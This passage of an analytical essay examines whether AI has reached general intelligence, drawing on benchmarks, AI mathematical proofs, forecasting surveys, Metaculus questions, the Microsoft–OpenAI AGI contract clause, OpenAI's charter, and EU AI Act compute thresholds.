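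Forrester, by contrast, concluded that Astra barely met the definition of an early stage of AGI that the consultancy had published thirteen months before. Astra qualified for self-learning only with the special software that preserved its memory, and Forrester described its ability to collaborate as thin. Forrester deserves credit for setting its standard before seeing Astra's results. A definition set in advance can still be too easy to meet, though. This one requires a system to work out what its user wants, but not to learn the user's preferences over months, as a colleague would.

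### Paid work

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cited economic evidence against the claim that AGI had arrived. One economist estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and only a minority of firms reported meaningful returns. Such figures are weak evidence about ability, since firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works well. Giving AI systems real jobs and counting how many they can do is more informative.

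*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was published. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

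In the same announcement, GPT-6 Astra, the model that Huang called AGI, scored about 21%, meaning it could do roughly one in five of these projects to a professional standard. On this evidence, Astra fell well short of the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, but adding physical work would hardly strengthen the case that Astra met the definition.

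The models compare better with individual people. Few architects can also animate a film and program a game, so 41.3% across all these trades may be more than any one person could achieve. By Chen and colleagues' standard, the score therefore supports general intelligence. Yet models that get close to full marks on difficult exams still fail more than half of these complete jobs, as their critics would have predicted.

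### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AI's progress in mathematics is the clearest evidence that February's objections are out of date. One commenter on Leiter Reports wrote that month that language models could only interpolate, or fill in the space between examples they had seen. He saw no evidence that they could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any.

Another commenter replied at the time that the distinction breaks down when each example has many features. Suppose we have seen 99 cases, each described by a list of independent numbers. A new case has a 98% chance of falling within the range of the old ones on any single number. With 500 numbers, the chance of falling within the range on all of them is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Nearly every new case therefore falls outside the old range on at least one number, so a system that handles new cases well must be doing more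 than filling gaps between the cases it has seen.

Events have since made the argument easier. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* describes how AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A day later OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls the two big open problems in optimization.

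In February, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus could still play down AI's mathematical results. The solved problems came from Paul Erdős's long list, and some had stayed open because few people had tried them. Researchers had also found several of the AI solutions already in the literature. Neither explanation applies to problems that experts had worked on for decades.

They also argued, based on remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao, that the models mainly searched and recombined existing techniques. This may still be true of some of the new proofs, and mathematicians will have to study them to find out. But human mathematicians also recombine existing techniques in much of their work, so recombination is not a reason to deny that a system is intelligent.

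These proofs belong in or near the third tier, which Chen and colleagues said general intelligence does not require. They are strong evidence of depth but much weaker evidence of breadth. Computers can check proofs automatically, which makes mathematics unusually convenient for training a model, and few clients' projects have a similar automatic check. The results also come from several systems, so no single system can be credited with all of them. As the AGI Society points out about Navier–Stokes, one OpenAI model's abilities are not evidence of another's.

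### Where the sides part

By the end of 2026 there was little disagreement about which problems the machines had solved. Chen and colleagues think that enough good performance of the right kinds establishes general intelligence. Maudlin disagrees, and Vannacci sets a condition that performance alone can't meet, so no future benchmark could settle the dispute with either of them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus are in between, because much of what they ask for is better performance in unfamiliar situations, which researchers can test.

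A second disagreement is over whether a system needs lasting learning and its own goals to be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from intelligence, while Conner considers it necessary. This is partly a choice of definition, but if Conner is right, systems that wait for instructions should keep failing at long, loosely specified work even as their exam scores rise. If they come to do that work well, it will be hard to say what they still lack.

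They also disagree about whom to compare the machine with. Chen and colleagues ask whether it is as capable as an individual person, who is ignorant of most subjects and bad at many tasks. Walsh asks whether it can do everything people can, including the simplest things. A system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove but fails at a game any eight-year-old can play would certainly fall short of Walsh's standard, though it could meet Chen and colleagues'.

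## Forecasts and surveys of when it will arrive

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve and on what they would count as AGI. Some definitions are based on human-likeness, such as a machine that can do everything people can do or one that can pass for a person. The forecast date partly reflects the choice of definition, however well the forecaster understands the technology.

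### Waiting for the slowest ability

Suppose general intelligence consists of ten abilities, and machines reach human level at them in 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2030, 2036 and 2050. The date of "AGI" then depends on how many of these abilities the definition requires.

| Abilities required | Date |
|---|---|
| Half | 2025 |
| Eight of the ten | 2030 |
| Nine of the ten | 2036 |
| All ten | 2050 |

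Two people who agree on all ten dates can therefore give AGI forecasts 25 years apart. The date for "all of them" also depends heavily on the slowest ability. Removing that ability from the list moves the date from 2050 to 2036, while the date for "half" stays at 2025.

Uncertainty pushes back the forecast for the strict milestone, which requires all ten abilities, even further. If each ability independently has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A forecaster who is confident about each ability should therefore still expect at least one to be missing in 2040. The same advances would probably bring several abilities at once, which would raise the figure, but not above 90%.

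"All ten" is the right milestone for readers who want to know when machines could take over any job. It misleads those who take 2050 as the date when machines begin to matter, because nine of the ten abilities will have existed for at least 14 years by then.

The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, come closest to testing this on real forecasters. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In the journal version, which has the same title, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

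One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 estimated when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

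| Milestone | 50% chance by, 2022 survey | 50% chance by, 2023 survey | 10% chance by, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the surveyed researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. Perhaps only the word "occupations" made respondents think of physical work, or perhaps they answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

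The order of the questions suggests another explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. This drew their attention to the slowest item, which is what determines the date in the ten-ability example. The people asked about tasks did not answer these questions first, and may have imagined a generally capable machine without considering everything that "every task" includes.

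Their answers fit that guess. In the same survey, the forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2050, or 27 years away. That is three years later than the forecast for machines outperforming human workers at every task. The two dates do not strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than human workers at such problems without solving any. But they look odd if respondents based their forecast for every task on when machines would master the hardest one.

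Even the format of a question had a large effect on forecasts. Respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave a combined answer of 17 years away. When others gave probabilities for fixed years instead, their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. Both groups had the same definition, so a difference between forecasts for two milestones doesn't show that the milestones caused it.

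AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the forecasts for tasks and occupations and reporting a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This is better than quoting 2047 alone, although the pooled range doesn't show how much the forecasts depended on which question was asked.

Forecasts seem to be earlier when the milestone is less demanding. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a median of 2040 to 2050 for machines that match a typical person in most professions. AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which asked about machines that can do every task, gave 2061. The two surveys had different respondents, so this is only weak support. People also confuse the wordings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a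 RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, uses Müller and Bostrom's phrase "most human professions" in describing the 69-year gap, which makes the gap look less strange than it is.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on other forecasting questions) using a strict definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human. It is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the human baseline can't rise as people adopt AI.

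The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The panel was forecasting when more than half of its members would agree that AGI existed, rather than when AGI itself would arrive. A panellist who expected colleagues to resist admitting it would have reason to give a later date, so the forecast may include an allowance for the AI effect.

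### A scale from the village idiot to Einstein

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people imagine intelligence on a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein, but that the two would be almost at the same point on a scale covering all possible minds. A machine could improve steadily for decades while everyone still called it stupid, because it was below the dullest human. It might then cross the whole human range in a short time and seem to have made a sudden leap. Forecasts of when it would reach the human range would have been far too late if they were based on how clever it seemed.

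Chess programs, however, took thirty years to cross the upper part of the human range, which gave observers plenty of warning. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played in amateur tournaments at about the level of an ordinary club player, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

Mathematics fits the idea of a narrow human range much better. In August 2023 ChatGPT 3.5 beat the average adult on school problems but still got about a fifth of the easiest ones wrong. In November 2026 AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, settling a question open since the late 1970s. AI took about three years to go from somewhere in the middle of the human range to proving a result no mathematician had been able to prove. So the human range can be narrow, but its width depends on the skill and probably on how much effort developers put into that skill.

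Percentage scores can also make steady progress look sudden, even when human vanity plays no part. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem start at 1 to 99 and triple every six months. Over three years, its scores would be 1%, 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71% and 88%. The score rises by only seven points in the first year, but by 50 points between the eighteenth and thirtieth months. Someone who drew a straight line through the first three scores would expect about 22% at the end of three years, rather than 88%.

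Progress has been steadier on ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments from experienced workers of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. The researchers found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If the trend continues, they expect models to produce work of minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030.

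This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who argued partly that steady progress looks sudden to people using the wrong scale. The improvement looked gradual to the workers, who were judging whether the output was good enough for the job rather than placing the machine between a dull person and a genius.

Another fault of a single scale is that it ranks tasks by how hard people find them. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 remark that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match one-year-olds at perception and movement. They also cite Marvin Minsky's explanation that we overrate the intelligence needed for tasks that take conscious effort. Calculus feels harder than riding a bicycle, so we expect it to be harder for a machine too.

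AI researchers seem to have made the same mistake in 2023. They expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years but to need 27 to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. When asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, they named "computer and mathematical" jobs most often, with 91 answers. They may have had other reasons for that choice, such as the belief that somebody has to automate everything else first. Their forecast for mathematics did not improve with time. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and if the solution holds up, their date was almost thirty years too late.

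This is probably the best evidence that human-likeness distorts forecasts, and it concerns the order in which abilities arrive more than the definition of AGI. The same habit can also make forecasts too early, so the evidence doesn't show that every date for AGI is too late. People who see a machine master something hard may assume that it can do everything easier, as some of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants seem to have done.

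### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that avoids the scale from dull to brilliant but keeps a human unit. Researchers first time skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. They then give the tasks to a model and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to how long each task takes a person. In simplified form,

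chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model completes half of all 8-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 10% of 72-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is then 2 hours.

The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and a model with a horizon of 8 hours can't necessarily do a day's work in any job. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. Adding up a thousand numbers by hand might take a person an hour, but a calculator could do it instantly. The tasks therefore have to be ones where the time a person takes also reflects how hard the task is for a machine.

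Human time works here roughly as horsepower does for engines. An engine doesn't have to move like a horse, and the scale extends beyond a horse's strength. Similarly, a model's score doesn't depend on whether it solves a task the way a human would. The main practical limit is the need to pay skilled people to attempt ever longer tasks.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This helps explain why progress can feel abrupt. A model moves from one-minute to two-minute tasks as quickly as it moves from tasks of one working day to tasks of two, but only the second change is likely to alter how a company organises its work.

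The measure also provides a clear test of forecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year had appeared in under three weeks.

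The same experts gave even odds of an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours requires about 2.4 doublings, which would take less than nine months at the pace METR reported in November. The experts' median allowed around four years. The pace might slow, and METR's figure is for the 50% horizon, but disagreement about what intelligence means cannot explain the difference, because the question did not mention intelligence.

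### Turing tests in the small print

A forecasting website has to decide in advance what will settle each question, so its questions can preserve an old idea of human-likeness. Metaculus, where thousands of people forecast public events, has two well-known examples.

The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a user called Anthony opened in January 2020. A single system has to score high on pronoun questions like the Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, learn to explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and pass a Turing test of the sort that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail.

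No machine can win the Loebner Prize silver medal any more, because the contest was last held in 2019. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), a separate Metaculus question, was therefore resolved as "Ambiguous". Metaculus' question on weakly general AI can still be resolved because it requires only a test of the same type, but someone has to organise one and persuade the administrators that it is similar enough. In October 2025 that question was still open, and the community's estimate was October 2027.

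The harder question, on "general" AI, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio. The judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. The system must also show broad knowledge and programming skill, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. In copies of the question kept by Longterm Wiki, the estimated date was April 2033 as of 26 February 2026 and September 2032 as of 15 March.

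Headlines about the Turing test don't settle either question. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), published in The Week, reported that two language models had passed, and *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) adds GPT-5. The news came from Jones and Bergen's experiments, in which no conversation lasted longer than fifteen minutes. A two-hour test with determined judges would be much harder for a machine, partly because it would have to hide for longer that it knows more than a person would. A developer that doesn't want its product to pretend to be human might never enter it in such a test.

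Either question could therefore, in principle, stay open long after the abilities it was meant to detect had arrived. It is hard to say how much this delays the forecasts. The estimate for the harder question is about five years later than the one for the easier question, but the harder question also requires a robot and a longer conversation, and the estimates come from different months. Metaculus could estimate the delay by asking the same forecasters about the same list without the Turing test.

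Sarma and colleagues expect the need for checkable conditions, on balance, to make Metaculus dates earlier than those in expert surveys, because a short list is easier to satisfy than a broad idea of general intelligence. They may well be right, since a system could meet all the conditions and still be poor at most jobs. However, the Turing test probably makes an otherwise easy list harder to satisfy, for reasons that have little to do with generality.

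Fixed conditions have the advantage that nobody can change them after seeing which machine is about to succeed, but forecasts can still move. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The conditions stayed much the same, so most of that 37-year change must reflect new beliefs about the speed of progress.

### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

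In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
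| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

These errors were about speed. Revenue doesn't depend on whether the product thinks like a person, and a computer can check the answers to FrontierMath problems. Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so drawing a straight line through the first few scores gives a misleading forecast.

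Human-likeness may have played a part in Todd's forecast about unsolved mathematics. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Such a gap would exist if machines merely reproduced what people had already worked out. Expecting it was not obviously a prejudice, since nobody had yet seen a model go beyond existing knowledge on that scale. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

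"Almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair summary of Todd's evidence but too broad as a general rule, because all the evidence comes from one unusually fast period and much of it concerns mathematics, programming and money, where AI did especially well. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

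Other reviews rate the forecasters as more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a computer-use test, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) reviewed AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the overall result "just right". Forecasters don't always underestimate machines, as they would if they were constantly prejudiced against them.

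### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement about dates but not all of it. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Experts also disagree about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a question that leaves little room for different definitions. In a 2025 survey that the RAND report cites, a quarter of experts gave this at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

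None of these surveys, questions or scorecards isolates the effect of a human-like standard on forecasts. AI Impacts came closest by giving different groups different milestones, but the groups also saw different instructions and preliminary questions. A proper test would randomly assign people to forecast when AI will have half of a stated list of abilities, 90% of it, or all of it, and keep everything else the same. It would also ask everyone for a date for each ability. Researchers could then calculate when each person should expect AI to have all the abilities, given their own beliefs, and only a forecast later than that would suggest bias.

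### Legg's "Minimal AGI" and Hassabis's 1911 test

Two founders of Google DeepMind use different standards for AGI. One of them, Shane Legg, says "Minimal AGI" needs to handle only the cognitive tasks that people typically can. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), he gave it a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2028, with 65% as a provisional figure.

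Demis Hassabis's standard for AGI is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that he expected AGI within two to three years (late 2028 or 2029) and quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

In the ten-ability example, Legg's standard is closer to "most of them" and Hassabis's to "all of them", yet their dates seem to be only a year or two apart. If progress is fast enough, even the slowest ability arrives soon after the others, and the choice of standard matters less. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which also had a strict definition, gave a median of 2050, about twenty years later than Hassabis, most likely because the panel expects slower progress. Hassabis knows more about unreleased systems than most of the panel, but he runs a company that benefits when people believe AGI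 is near.

Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. By then Einstein had published special relativity and some early ideas about gravity, and he completed the general theory in 1915. The test has merit because the criterion is stated in advance, the right answer is known, and a system that passed could not have copied the answer unless later writing had leaked into its training data.

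Requiring a system trained on text from before 1911 to produce a new theory of physics is far too strict a test of general intelligence. Almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed it, and those physicists were certainly generally intelligent. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Researchers could check this by first testing whether the same system could master ordinary physics of the period.

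## Contracts and laws that turn on a definition of general AI

For several years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, held rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse or shrink once OpenAI built AGI. Billions of dollars depended on whether it had, so the two companies needed a way to settle a question that researchers had never agreed on.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The restriction to "pre-AGI" had a public purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group that campaigned over OpenAI's change of corporate structure, explains that OpenAI had reserved AGI for its nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit could then have kept AGI off the market if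 that was best for humanity.

The announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, set a different standard. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in economic terms, almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does. A system could meet that standard by being somewhat better than ordinary workers at most jobs, without being a world expert in anything.

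According to *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, by The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry considered AGI a fantasy. A vague term in a contract does little harm as long as everyone agrees that nothing meets it.

The companies later added a much stricter condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report on an unpublished 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this condition was added to the comparison with human workers, and notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

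The $100 billion threshold was based on what OpenAI owed its investors, and it gives odd results as a test of intelligence. If three companies built equally capable AGIs and competed on price, each might earn too little to qualify, while a monopolist with a weaker product might earn enough. Because the condition concerned the ability to generate profits, someone would still have had to forecast sales to judge whether a system met it.

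Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). The companies changed the procedure on 28 October, when OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not name the panel's members or its criteria. On the published terms, the panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but it could not rule that OpenAI had reached AGI unless OpenAI declared it first.

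In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. To reassure people about their earlier deal, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 27 February that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They did not publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it still included the $100 billion.

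On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another revision in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. The new terms compare with the October terms as follows.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned |
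| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. It describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. He is probably right, because payments that don't depend on OpenAI's progress would not stop if it built AGI. But the full contract is not public, and the terms on research methods could still contain an AGI trigger.

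### Who gained from an early finding

Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report on the April revision, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of revenue. If revenue were $50 billion a year, a finding one year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it might recover up to $2.7 billion through the value of its shares, but it would still lose at least $7.3 billion and its exclusive licence.

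Each company had reasons both for and against a declaration of AGI. Until OpenAI declared AGI, the October agreement limited the computing power of any models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI, so a declaration would have given Microsoft more freedom. For OpenAI, a declaration in the earlier years would have risked a break with Microsoft, which supplied much of its money and computing.

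An executive with $10 billion a year at stake has a reason to want a higher or lower standard, even without any view about human minds. Unlike anthropocentric bias, this motive's direction depends on who pays. If Microsoft had owed OpenAI money until AGI arrived, its lawyers would presumably have argued for an easier test. One way to detect the motive is therefore to check whether people's standards change when their financial interests do. The $100 billion condition may reflect such a motive, since it made AGI harder to declare and protected the investors who would have lost from a declaration, but the negotiators' reasons are not public.

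The heads of both companies dismissed AGI as a milestone while their contract depended on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the panel agreement. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came, which could let OpenAI choose a definition that its system already met.

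The April revision changes how to read later announcements. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally thought "we're there", OpenAI's payments to Microsoft apparently no longer depended on such a claim. A year earlier, he might have made the same remark to start a dispute with Microsoft. Without that motive, the remark is more likely to be sincere, although Brockman also risked less by making it.

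Fixed dates are much easier to apply than a finding of AGI, but the companies gave up the clause's original purpose by adopting them. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. The clause stopped serving that purpose in October 2025, when Microsoft's rights first extended to models built after AGI. Not For Private Gain calls nonprofit control of AGI a core part of why OpenAI existed, and says it is regrettable that the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not preserve that control when they approved the new structure.

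### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, contains another commitment that depends on AGI. To avoid a race late in AGI development without time for safety precautions, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

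The charter does not name anyone to judge whether a rival is close, so the decision falls to OpenAI. OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously, was ahead, and had a better-than-even chance of succeeding, and it would lose its business lead if it answered yes to all four.

Someone could argue that Anthropic already met the condition in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index of paid freelance projects, and at the recent rate of improvement, a score above 50% within two years seems likely. OpenAI could reply that the index leaves out physical work, that it has stronger models in development, or that it disagrees with Anthropic about safety. Some of these replies may be good, but OpenAI would be the one judging them, and it has a stake in the outcome.

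The clause also works best when one project has a clear lead. If several companies are equally close to general AI, OpenAI can say that none of them is getting there first, even though a race is most dangerous then.

The clause is still formally in place, but it is weak. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required OpenAI's new company, as a condition of the restructuring, to use the charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewed commitment to step aside, but added that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

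In *Our principles*, published the day before the April revision, Altman (2026) did not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Collaborating is a weaker commitment than ceasing to compete. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes further than Altman's text, which does not withdraw the charter. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

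In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on its mission, that it still stood by the promise, and to describe what it had done to prepare. OpenAI does not appear to have answered. A useful answer would specify who outside OpenAI will judge closeness and how they will measure it, before any particular rival seems likely to meet that measure.

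### Laws that count operations

Legislators can avoid much of this trouble by not asking whether a system is AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model can meet this definition without matching humans or acting autonomously.

"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, however much computing its developers used.

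The Act puts further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", including testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents. A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

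where tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line.

A developer can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before training starts, and nobody has to decide whether the finished model thinks like a person. This leaves little room for the AI effect or the ELIZA effect. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

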